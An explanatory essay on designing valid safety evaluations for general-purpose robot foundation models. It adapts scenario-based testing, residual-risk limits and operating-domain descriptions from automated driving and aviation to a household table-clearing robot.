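# Building valid safety evaluations for general-purpose robot foundation models

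## Robot foundation models and how automated driving is tested

A robot foundation model is a large learned model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements across many tasks, and often across many kinds of robot. Engineers train it on recordings of robots under human control, on simulation, on video of people, and on images and text from the web. A user can then instruct it, usually in ordinary language, to do tasks that nobody programmed individually. Testers therefore cannot list everything the robot is supposed to do, as they could when earlier robot learning produced a separate model for each robot, task and place.

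Developers mostly measure the safety of robot foundation models by counting collisions or rule violations on hand-picked test scenes, usually in simulation. Makers of automated cars faced a related difficulty some years earlier, because roads present more situations than anyone can test. They responded by developing a vocabulary for describing situations, along with standards and test methods. Much of this carries over to robots, but some of it fails, partly because a robot has to touch things to do its job.

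### From instruction to movement

The most common type of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a term introduced with Google DeepMind's RT-2 in 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as starting from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text what cups and sinks look like and what people say about them. Further training on robot data teaches it to output movements.

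The trained model is a policy, which maps what the robot observes to what it does. At time *t*, the observation *o*ₜ = [*I*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ, *q*ₜ] consists of the camera images *I*ₜ, the instruction *ℓ*ₜ and the robot's own state *q*ₜ, such as its joint positions. The policy π(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ) gives a probability distribution over action chunks *A*ₜ = [*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊H₋₁], each a short run of *H* future movements. Many current VLAs sample the chunk randomly, so two attempts from the same starting position can go differently, and one attempt without incident is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

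An episode is one attempt at one task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The tester arranges the kitchen and gives the instruction. The model receives the first images and outputs a chunk, a controller converts the chunk into motor commands, the arm moves, and the cameras supply new images for the next chunk. This repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The loop is closed because each movement changes what the model receives next. An open-loop test only compares the model's output with a recording, so it cannot show what the robot would do after knocking the cup over.

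Gao and colleagues then suppose that the gripper closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. The missed grasp alone does not show which of these happened. Correct washing motions also do not show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own measurement, as does harm.

Large VLAs compute only a few times a second. Kadam and Parsa give one to three times for RT-2 and about six for OpenVLA, an open model from 2024. Chunks let the robot keep moving between computations, but it is always carrying out a plan based on an earlier image. If someone's hand enters the workspace after that image was taken, the current chunk does not account for it. A simulator that pauses while the model computes does not reproduce this delay. Most VLAs also take only the current moment as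 input, so the input does not include a child who has just walked behind a cupboard.

### The leading models in late 2026

No single ranking is enough to show which model is best. On 5 December 2026, AMP1 led RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, succeeding in 86.0% of 3,000 episodes. NVIDIA labels AMP1 an agentic language model, meaning that a language model acts as an agent and issues commands to the robot. The best VLA, BiMind v0.5, succeeded in 49.2% of episodes, and π0.5, a widely used open model, in 28.0%. Several world-action models, which predict future camera images together with actions, scored between those two VLAs; Praxis-1, for example, reached 46.2%.

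Other policies lead in *RoboColiseum* (2026), which scores twelve policies from 0 to 100. Prime-0 has 77.54 points and HiDream-O1-Embodied has 76.92, but HiDream-O1-Embodied succeeded in only 39.9% of episodes on RoboLab-120. The scales differ and each team trained its model differently, so these numbers cannot be used for fine comparisons.

Some of the strongest candidates are missing from such lists. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a Google DeepMind VLA that controls entire humanoids, but only early-access partners can use it and RoboLab-120 has no entry for it. A separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs the VLA step by step and can stop the robot when a person comes too close. A test of the VLA alone would leave out that protection, so evaluations should test the combination that will run on the robot.

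Training sets have grown quickly. Xiaomi (2026) trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation data, compared with about 10,000 hours for π0, a leading model of 2024. Models have also become easier to adapt. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) introduced a service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them from the cloud. This complicates safety evaluation because fine-tuning produces a new policy that may not have been tested.

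Both rankings score task performance. RoboLab-120 also reports the speed and smoothness of the arm, which are somewhat relevant to safety, but a robot can hit something during one of its tasks and still complete the task.

### Why driving turned to scenarios

Serious crashes are too rare to test an automated car well by driving it a long way and counting crashes. On US roads, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles. A car with exactly that death rate would have a chance of about e^(−*m*/100,000,000) of covering *m* miles without a death, which drops below 5% only at around 300 million miles. A developer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the car does no worse than average. A substantial change to the software would put that result in doubt.

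Most of those miles would also be uneventful. Scenario-based testing concentrates on the situations that matter and repeats them in simulation or on a test track. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) note in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the ISO 21448 standard and United Nations Regulation R157 both require such testing. A further UN regulation on automated driving followed in June 2026.

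In this method, a scene is the fixed surroundings, the moving people and objects, and the relations among them at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that link them. The operating domain, called the operational design domain (ODD) in driving, is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a car, it might be motorways in daylight without snow. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives the example of a mobile robot validated for a mapped warehouse aisle with the expected lighting, floor, foot traffic and distance to workers, but not for the loading dock.

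Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in plain words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, and only a concrete scenario can be run. In the table below, the ranges for the car come from Birkemeyer and colleagues, and the robot's numbers are invented for illustration.

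| Level | Automated car | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian crosses the street in front of a car in a city | A person reaches into the sink while the robot carries a cup to it |
| Logical | Car at 20–60 km/h; pedestrian at 2–6 km/h | Arm at 0.1–0.5 m/s; hand enters 0.1–0.6 m from the cup; cup empty or full |
| Concrete | Car at 45 km/h; pedestrian at 5 km/h | Arm at 0.3 m/s; hand enters 0.2 m from the cup; cup full |

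The logical level matters most in planning a test, because it turns a story into a space that a program can search or sample. That space grows quickly, from 81 concrete scenarios for two parameters with nine values each to about 3.5 billion for ten such parameters. The ranges also don't show how often each value occurs, so a logical scenario can include a hand ten centimetres from the cup without indicating whether this happens hourly or once a year.

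### Harm without a fault

Scenarios became central to driving standards because engineers broadened what they meant by a safety failure. The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, such as a dead sensor. But automated cars can cause harm even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the sources of danger SOTIF covers: gaps in the specification, limits of performance, and misuse the developer could have foreseen.

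A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design or the learned model that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and leads to unsafe behaviour. Suppose a robot's training data never included a human hand near the cup, so the model never learned to stop for one. This insufficiency is present in every episode but usually has no effect. When someone reaches into the sink, which is the triggering condition, the arm keeps moving and hits their hand, although no part of the robot is broken. For learned models, this kind of failure is probably more important than failures caused by broken parts, because the models' limits come from training data and do not appear in any specification.

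ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas:

- Known and not hazardous: the robot carries a cup across an empty kitchen, and tests have shown that it does so safely.
- Known and hazardous: testers have watched the arm hit a hand at the sink and can reproduce it.
- Unknown and hazardous: some arrangement of steam, glass and low sun makes the arm swing towards a person, and nobody has come across it yet.
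- Unknown and not hazardous: all the situations that nobody has considered and that would turn out fine.

The developer's task is to shrink the two hazardous areas. Searching for triggering conditions turns unknown hazards into known ones. The developer then retrains the model, adds a safeguard or narrows the operating domain until the known hazard is gone. Finally, the developer has to argue that the residual risk, which is the expected rate of harm over everything the robot will meet in use, is small enough.

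That last step is the standard's weak point. According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but does not specify how to determine the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, or how to generate test scenarios. They reviewed 159 papers on scenario generation for driving and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements. Their review covers work published before 2023, so newer techniques may do better.

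Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the robot system as well as the scenario, so a scenario can move to a different area when the model changes. A customer who fine-tunes a robot foundation model on two hundred new demonstrations may remove one hazard and create another. The developer's list of known safe scenarios describes the original policy and may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, fills part of the gap that ISO 21448 leaves. It sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving on limited-access highways, from defining the relevant scenarios to running the tests and judging the results. Its yardstick is the set of crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. To find critical scenarios systematically, testers ask what could disturb each part of the driving task: perceiving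 the surroundings, judging the traffic and controlling the vehicle. Heavy rain disturbs perception, a car cutting in disturbs the judgement of traffic, and a gust of wind disturbs control. The same questions make sense for a robot, but in many VLAs one network perceives, judges and chooses movements, so a tester cannot easily examine these parts one at a time.

### What a benchmark score supports

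Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one. Kadam and Parsa describe two independent checks on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most often. In one, OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90% on the standard scenes but fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. π0.5 did better but scored only 38% on one group of tasks. In the other, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The original scores correctly measured performance on the standard scenes but did not support the claim that the models had learned the tasks.

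The same doubt applies to collision rates, along with some others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and compared them with established practice in safety engineering. They found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A typical benchmark, applied to robots, would count a nudged chair and a crushed finger as one collision each.

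Most of the benchmarks in the review test language models, and the researchers treat their exact counts as indications of a trend. Some of their findings do not apply to robots. For example, they criticise the 68% of benchmarks that use a single isolated exchange with the model, but a closed-loop robot episode already consists of many steps. Their criticism of pass-or-fail scores applies fully to robots.

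So does their point about exposure, meaning how often each situation comes up in use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the prevalence of the situation:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in use

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model, which refused 97.8% of harmful test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and hate requests 0.14%. The calibrated frequencies of unsafe answers are about 1 per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hate, at least a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. The formula crudely assumes that every answer other than a refusal is unsafe.

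They suggest reading a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, since real use brings situations that the benchmark lacks. That can hold for a test set that resembles ordinary use, but testers of cars and robots often fill their sets with dangerous situations on purpose, and the failure rate can then be far above the rate in use. In the calibration example, a failure rate of 4.9% on hate requests shrinks to 0.007% of all requests. Unless we know how often such scenes occur in use, a collision rate on scenes that people picked or designed gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the real rate.

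### Where robots differ from cars

Driving is a single task of reaching a destination while obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions, so an engineer can list the kinds of situation it involves. A robot foundation model, however, accepts whatever its user types. Even washing a cup poses different hazards if the cup is cracked, if it holds bleach, or if someone is still drinking from it. The instruction is therefore part of the scenario, and no parameter range covers everything that people might ask for.

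Contact is also harder to evaluate for robots than for cars. A car that touches another road user has almost always failed, so a collision count is easy to interpret. But a robot has to touch things to do its work. It must press a sponge against a cup, push a drawer shut and perhaps take an object from a person's hand, and the force needed to close a drawer may be too much for a person's wrist. Contact can also have lasting effects. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan. Water spilled in one episode can leave the floor wet for the next, but most test suites reset the scene between episodes.

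We know least about exposure, meaning how often robots encounter each hazard. Driving researchers can draw on databases of real traffic, and data-driven methods were the most common way to generate scenarios among the papers that Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed. Nothing comparable seems to exist for general-purpose robots. The training collections are large, and Xiaomi's spans more than 1,700 settings in homes, businesses, factories and outdoors, but they record what the collectors set out to record and don't show how often children, pets or boiling pans turn up beside a working arm. Without those rates, a tester who has measured precisely how often a robot hits a hand that is in the sink still can't estimate how many injuries a year to expect.

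## Stating the harm, the exposure and the acceptable risk

Suppose a company wants to sell a one-armed mobile robot that clears tables in homes while people are present. The robot runs 20 episodes an hour, each starting with a used table and ending with a cleared one. Before choosing a test of whether the robot is safe, the company must decide which harms count, who might suffer them and what rate of harm is acceptable. These decisions determine what the test must measure and how long it must run.

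Under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the road-vehicle standard on harm that occurs without a fault, developers specify acceptance criteria for the residual risk before they look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A team that sets the criteria afterwards will be tempted to choose a limit that its robot has already met.

### What the claim has to contain

| Part of the claim | Too vague to test | Table-clearing robot |
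|---|---|---|
| Harm | Collisions | An injury from contact with the robot or something it is holding |
| People | Users | Everyone in the home, including children and visitors |
| Unit | None | An hour in which the robot is working |
| System | The model | One version of the model on one type of arm, with its controller and safety stop |
| Conditions | Homes | Clearing tables in homes that fit a written description |
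| Limit | Low | One injurious contact per million hours |

The limit of one injurious contact per million hours is only an illustration. At 20 episodes an hour, it amounts to 5 injurious contacts in 100 million episodes. If 100,000 homes each used the robot for an hour a day and it only just met the limit, it would injure about 37 people a year. The claim covers only injurious contacts because a robot that brushes someone's sleeve has done no harm. Force limits help to distinguish injurious contacts from harmless ones.

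The choice of unit can change which robots pass. With a limit per episode, a robot that works twice as fast may injure twice as many people per hour and still comply. With a limit per hour, a robot can lower its injury rate by standing idle, so the table counts only working hours. A limit per item handled may suit a warehouse, but in a home it would allow more injuries when the robot handles thirty glasses than when it handles three plates.

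Claims of this kind already exist for cars. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system that is allowed to cause one traffic conflict that people could not generally control per 20,000 hours of operation, counted at intersections where the car has no protected right of way. They also want a confidence level set for each requirement. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the 20,000-hour target, a developer needs about 60,000 hours of error-free driving, on a mix of roads that matches how customers will drive.

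### Residual risk as an average over scenarios

The quantity to compare with the limit is the residual risk. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define it as an expectation, which for a list of separate scenarios is a weighted sum:

R = E[f(x)] = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here *x* is a scenario, P is the exposure distribution, and f(*x*) is 1 if the scenario ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The safety claim is R < θ, where θ is the limit. For the table-clearing robot, θ is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per episode.

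Suppose someone reaches across the table in one episode out of 100, and the robot injures that person in one such episode out of 100,000. These cases alone contribute 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁷ to R, which is twice the limit. To meet the limit, the robot's injury rate would have to be below one in 200,000 of these episodes, even if it never hurt anyone in any other way. If people reached across in only one episode out of 1,000, the original rate of one in 100,000 would meet the limit. The same robot behaviour can therefore meet the limit in one group of homes and exceed it in another.

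P also depends on the robot. People may reach past a slow arm and keep away from a fast one, so a tester cannot learn the whole exposure distribution by filming homes without a robot. He and colleagues divide the variables by how much they depend on the system. Some, like the weather in driving, are unaffected by it, and testers can model them from ordinary data. Others depend strongly on the system, and for these they suggest assuming a reasonable worst case, such as people who try to defeat the safety measures. In a home, that could be a child who grabs the gripper. With such assumptions, R becomes a cautious upper estimate of injuries rather than a forecast.

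The formula also works if f(*x*) grades harm by severity, but in a single average, one death can still count the same as many bruises. Separate limits for each level of severity, with a much lower limit for deaths, avoid this.

### Three ways to support the claim

He et al. compare three approaches. One is empirical evaluation, in which testers run many scenarios and estimate R as the share that end in harm. Simulation takes far less time and money than real-world testing, but the simulated robot and surroundings differ from the real ones, so the estimate may be too low. Real-world testing removes that difference but exposes people to the hazards under study.

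Provable deterministic safety means having a mathematical proof that f(*x*) = 0 for every possible scenario. Engineers have produced such proofs for systems in simple surroundings. For large networks in complicated surroundings, a proof requires either enormous computation or assumptions so cautious that many harmless situations count as unsafe. He et al. point out that nobody can yet prove that an automated car will never crash in real traffic.

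They argue for provable probabilistic safety, which means proving that R lies below θ. Such a proof can tolerate harm in a few rare scenarios, so statistical methods can supply part of it, and the developer can lower θ step by step as the robot improves. In the simplest version, a tester draws N independent episodes from the exposure distribution. If none of them ends in harm, R is below θ with confidence

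1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ

For θ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 95% confidence, N is about 60 million episodes, or three million hours of clearing tables. Testers would have to simulate most of these, so He and colleagues add the possible errors to the measured harm rate:

R ≤ measured rate + sampling error + robot error + world error

The sampling error comes from running a finite number of episodes. The robot error is the difference in risk caused by the simulated robot not behaving exactly like the real one, and the world error is the difference caused by the simulated surroundings not behaving exactly like the real ones. If the right-hand side is below θ, so is R.

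He and colleagues would reduce the testing needed by combining statistics with formal proof. For the table-clearing robot, engineers might use the arm's braking distance and sensor range to prove that it cannot hit anyone who starts far enough away. If that proof covered 99% of episodes, testers could sample only the other 1%, where the limit would be 5 in a million. They would then need about 600,000 episodes without injury instead of 60 million.

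This saving applies only to the sampling error. In the researchers' derivation, the split leaves the robot error and the world error unchanged, and for home robots these may well be larger than the sampling error. Suppose a toddler pulls on the tablecloth in one of every 10 million real episodes, injuring someone each time, but the simulated homes never include this. That omission adds 10⁻⁷ to the world error, twice the limit, and no number of simulated episodes would reveal it. To bound the world error, a developer needs to know about events as rare as the injuries. He et al. acknowledge that these errors remain difficult to quantify and that nobody can yet guarantee that the method will work reliably in real applications. Without good bounds on the robot and world errors, the proof amounts to an empirical evaluation with a confidence interval.

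The developer also has to verify the bound again after each update, according to He and colleagues, because one update can greatly change a system's behaviour. They know of no effective solution in practical use, but hope that faster sampling methods will keep up with updates. Keeping up would be hard for a robot foundation model whose customers fine-tune it every week.

Even so, the inequality R < θ is probably the best form for the claim. A useful robot could meet this standard, unlike a requirement to prove safety in every scenario, and a reviewer can see from the list of errors where the evidence is weak. Until someone can bound those errors, a developer should call the result an estimate, not a proof.

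### Where acceptable limits come from

He et al. give three example thresholds for large-scale use: 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for automated cars, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. These thresholds measure different things, so they can't be placed on one scale.

The figure for cars, which He and colleagues call a crash rate, is a death rate. It comes from a survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. Liu, Wang and Vincent describe how it was estimated in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers in China showed people statements such as one road death a year for every 10,000 persons and asked how acceptable each was. The researchers estimated from the answers that half the respondents would accept 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year from self-driving vehicles.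 The same method in South Korea gave 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times as high. China's actual rate of road deaths was 376 times the Chinese survey figure, so people evidently live with much more risk than they say is acceptable in a survey.

In the 2019 survey, the level that half the respondents would accept counted as "broadly acceptable". A looser "tolerable" criterion required self-driving vehicles to be only four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) had about 400 people in the Netherlands choose between transport policies with different numbers of deaths and different travel times. These respondents gave more weight to deaths caused by automated vehicles than to other road deaths, but not enough to demand that the vehicles be orders of magnitude safer. They gave them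 more weight partly because such deaths are currently rare, so each one stands out. Deaths caused by home robots would presumably stand out for the same reason.

For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a European specification for small aeroplanes. In 2011 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published guidance on the corresponding American rules. That guidance applies the 10⁻⁹ limit only to commuter aeroplanes, the largest of four classes, and uses 10⁻⁶ for the lightest single-engine aeroplanes. Both limits apply to one failure condition, such as the loss of the primary flight instruments in cloud, not to the whole aircraft.

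The FAA derived the figure for light aeroplanes from accident history. These aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. That suggested a target of one fatal accident per 100,000 hours from all system failures together. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane had about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each. European regulators reached 10⁻⁹ for airliners similarly, by dividing 10⁻⁷ among an assumed 100 conditions.

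He and colleagues attribute the figure for manipulation to Howe and Liu's 2025 article in *Science Robotics* on the reliability of robotic manipulation in the real world. Most failed grasps hurt nobody, so the failure rate is not an injury rate. If a table holds five items, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per item means one failure in 2,000 episodes, or one every 100 working hours. Many households would accept a robot dropping a spoon that often, but the same rate of injuries would be 10,000 times the limit in the example.

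A maker of home robots therefore can't simply copy any of these numbers. The aviation method is more useful. The maker could set a tolerable total for the whole robot and divide it among hazards such as burns, cuts, crushed fingers and falls over the robot. If there were ten hazards with equal shares, each would get 5 × 10⁻⁹ per episode, and a test that covered only crushed fingers would have to meet that limit rather than the total. Aviation guidance also ties the limit to the severity of the outcome. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers airliners, a failure condition that causes physical distress and possibly injuries may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while one that kills several people must be about 10,000 times rarer.

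### A maximum rate or a careful human

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 34502, gives two typical ways to express a safety objective. One is a maximum rate, for example that a certain hazardous behaviour does not occur during a set number of test hours. The other is a reference model of performance, such as the standard's model of a competent and careful human driver or Waymo's model of an attentive driver.

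Testing against a maximum rate requires knowing the exposure distribution, because averaging over scenarios requires their weights. With a human reference, a tester can judge scenarios one at a time, which is an advantage for home robots because we know so little about their exposure. But a human reference doesn't limit the number of injuries. The test set may leave out the scenarios that cause most of them, and accidents that no human could have prevented don't count against the robot, however often it has them.

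A rate does not show who gets hurt or how. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The public would probably reject both, and a home robot could raise the same problem. Injuries from clearing tables are now mostly cuts and burns to the person doing it. A robot might prevent those injuries and cause fewer new ones, but the new victims could be toddlers standing nearby.

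Koopman and Widen also warn about failures with a common cause. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one bad update can lead to many severe crashes at once, and forecasts that treat failures as independent don't account for this. A robot maker that updates the robots in 100,000 homes overnight faces the same risk.

Licence tests, traffic law and crash statistics give meaning to "competent and careful" driving, but housework has no licence and few written rules. A robot could instead be judged against the injury rate of people doing the same work, though a fair comparison is hard to construct even for driving. Koopman and Widen list road type, weather, vehicle age, driver and victim among the factors that matter, and in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. For housework, a researcher would need to know how many people get hurt per table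 cleared, in homes with and without small children. Hospitals may record the injuries, but they have no reason to record how many tables people clear.

Defining the reference by behaviour may be more practical. Testers could watch careful adults clear tables while someone reaches across, a child runs past or a guest takes back a glass, and record when they pause, how they carry knives and how quickly they give way after a touch. The robot would have to avoid any injury that those adults avoided in the same scenario. Harmless contact would not count against it, because careful people bump into each other too.

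Testers could also have a skilled person operate the same robot remotely. Comparing the policy with that operator would separate the policy's mistakes from the limits of the arm and cameras, although the operator would set a low standard if the robot were clumsy. In either case, the developer still needs a maximum rate to limit the total harm. The human reference helps catch blunders that no competent person would make but that are rare enough to stay under that rate.

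### The model and the robot around it

A robot foundation model outputs movements, and whether a movement hurts someone depends on the arm's weight and speed, what it is holding and whether anything stops it in time. A claim about the model can cover how often it commands a hazardous movement on a particular robot, but a claim about injuries has to cover the whole robot, including any safety-rated stop. This is a protective function that runs separately from the learned model, such as a laser scanner that detects a person and cuts the power to the motors. The distinction matters when a developer sells one model to several robot makers, because a movement that is harmless on a light, slow arm could break a wrist on a heavy one.

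Machine-safety standards do set numerical limits on how often such stops may fail. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to level e by their average frequency of dangerous failure, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to act when needed. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and level e between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. IEC 62061, a related standard, uses the same two ranges for safety integrity levels 2 and 3. Engineers calculate the frequency from the failure rates of components such as relays and sensors, the redundancy in the system, and the share of faults that its self-checks catch.

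Level d allows up to one dangerous failure of the stop per million hours. The limit for the table-clearing robot is the same number, but it counts injuries. Suppose the policy makes a movement that would injure a person once every 100 hours. To meet the limit, the stop must catch all but one in 10,000 of these movements. If the scanner sits near the floor and misses hands above the table in 1% of cases, the robot injures someone every 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit, even though every component of the stop works perfectly. Component failures add to these injuries. When the policy relies on the stop this often, a dangerous failure will soon lead to an injury, so a stop that only just meets level d could use up the whole allowance by itself.

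These figures do not describe a learned policy, which fails differently from a component. Relays wear out at roughly random times, manufacturers can measure how often this happens, and adding a second relay helps because the two seldom fail together. A policy fails in situations its training did not prepare it for, and how often these arise depends more on the home than on the hours of operation. Adding a second copy of the model helps little, since both are likely to make the same mistake. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model that can stop a robot when someone comes too close, is a different model from the one it supervises, but its behaviour is also learned, so its developer cannot calculate its failure frequency from component failure rates either.

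Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty with design errors in complex systems. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter where the consequences of an error would be more severe. Development assurance can also be applied to the software of a safety-rated stop, because an engineer can write its requirements in a few pages. It is much harder to apply to a robot foundation model, because nobody wrote requirements for most of what the model has learned to do.

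## Describing the conditions in which the robot will work

The claim about the table-clearing robot applies to homes that fit a written description, which defines the robot's operating domain. Testers draw their scenarios from this domain, and an injury outside it does not refute the claim. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains why automated vehicles need such a description. A developer argues that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, so the argument is only as clear as the description of that context. Much of the method that automated-vehicle engineers use to write these descriptions also works indoors.

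### Six layers of a street

The six-layer model comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving that used it to describe motorways. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it to city streets:

1. Road network and traffic guidance, such as lanes, markings and signs
2. Roadside structures, such as buildings, trees and guardrails
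3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2, such as roadworks
4. Dynamic objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals, including parked cars
5. Environmental conditions, such as rain, light and ice
6. Digital information, such as the state of a traffic light or a message between cars

The first three layers stay fixed during a scenario, while the others can change. A tree beside the road belongs to layer 2, but it belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies across the road. Because the layers are separate, testers can reuse one junction with many kinds of traffic. They can also leave out layers that a component does not depend on, for example by testing a motion planner without weather. They can rarely leave out layers for a VLA, because one network handles both perception and movement.

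Each layer needs attributes with ranges, because a simulator cannot run a description such as "heavy snow". *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) takes its values from a British standard, BSI PAS 1883. The paper represents heavy snow as visibility of up to 500 metres, illuminance of 1 to 2,000 lux and road friction multiplied by 0.8, and night as illuminance below 1 lux. The two illuminance ranges conflict for heavy snow at night, so the software applies the more limiting one.

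Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what an observer could physically see. It contains no goals, values or norms, and it does not depend on which vehicle is under test. But a robot's domain has to include the arm and the instruction, because both affect the hazards.

### Behaviours crossed with conditions

Besides a list of conditions, a tester needs to know what the vehicle should do in them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 driving behaviours for this purpose. Eight are highway behaviours, such as changing lanes, and eight are city behaviours, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. The other five, such as lining up with a loading bay, are for hubs, meaning freight yards and depots. For each behaviour, an engineer writes down what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle must detect, how to measure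 the result and which conditions make it harder.

A scenario family is one behaviour *b* carried out under one set of conditions *ω*:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

Here Ωᵢ is the set of possible conditions in layer *i*. In the paper's example, an obstacle forces a vehicle to change lanes on a three-lane highway at night, in rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane and is 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the first vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, limit its sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the new lane within three seconds of completing the change. The required time to collision is 20% longer than in good conditions, but Shinde and colleagues give this figure only as an illustration.

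Changing the pass criterion with the conditions is useful. The list of behaviours is weaker, and is presented as illustrative and incomplete. Even with only four settings per layer, crossing the layers with the 21 behaviours gives 86,016 families, so testers have to choose among them and then measure how much of the space they covered.

Homes resemble hubs more than highways because each household has its own rules, such as which cupboard the knives go in and who may not have them. A hub has its own rules on top of traffic law, and Shinde and colleagues know of almost no published benchmarks for hubs.

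### A domain for the table-clearing robot

The robot version keeps the idea of layers but adds the robot's body and the instruction. The values below are illustrative.

| Part | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Table 65–80 cm high; passages at least 90 cm wide; dry, level floor | Stairs, gardens |
| Objects | Tableware up to 1.5 kg and 60 °C; table knives | Lit candles, carving knives, medicines |
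| People and animals | Up to six people of any age, and pets; seated, walking or reaching across | Crowded parties |
| Light and sensors | 50–2,000 lux at the table; clean cameras in their original positions | Candlelight, a smeared lens |
| Robot's body | One type of arm and gripper; arm speed up to 0.5 m/s | Other grippers, home-made attachments |
| Instruction | Requests to clear all or part of the table | Cooking, feeding a pet |

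Robot benchmarks already specify several of these parts. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which presents the RoboLab-120 benchmark, defines a test environment by its objects and their positions, the instruction, the robot, its sensors and actions, and variations in camera, lighting, background and pose. Its definition of a scene does not include people.

The row for people is also the hardest to fill from existing standards. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested a library robot and two cleaning robots and found that industrial test procedures mostly assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. Those procedures can still supply some attributes. One standard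 for safety scanners uses cylinders and cones to represent bodies and limbs, with surfaces ranging from black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like corduroy trousers, to white material that reflects 80–90%. A home version would add a toddler's height and speed, and someone lying on the floor. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark of household dilemmas, builds its scenarios from the person and household, their health, the room and the time of day, all of which could also help describe who is near the table.

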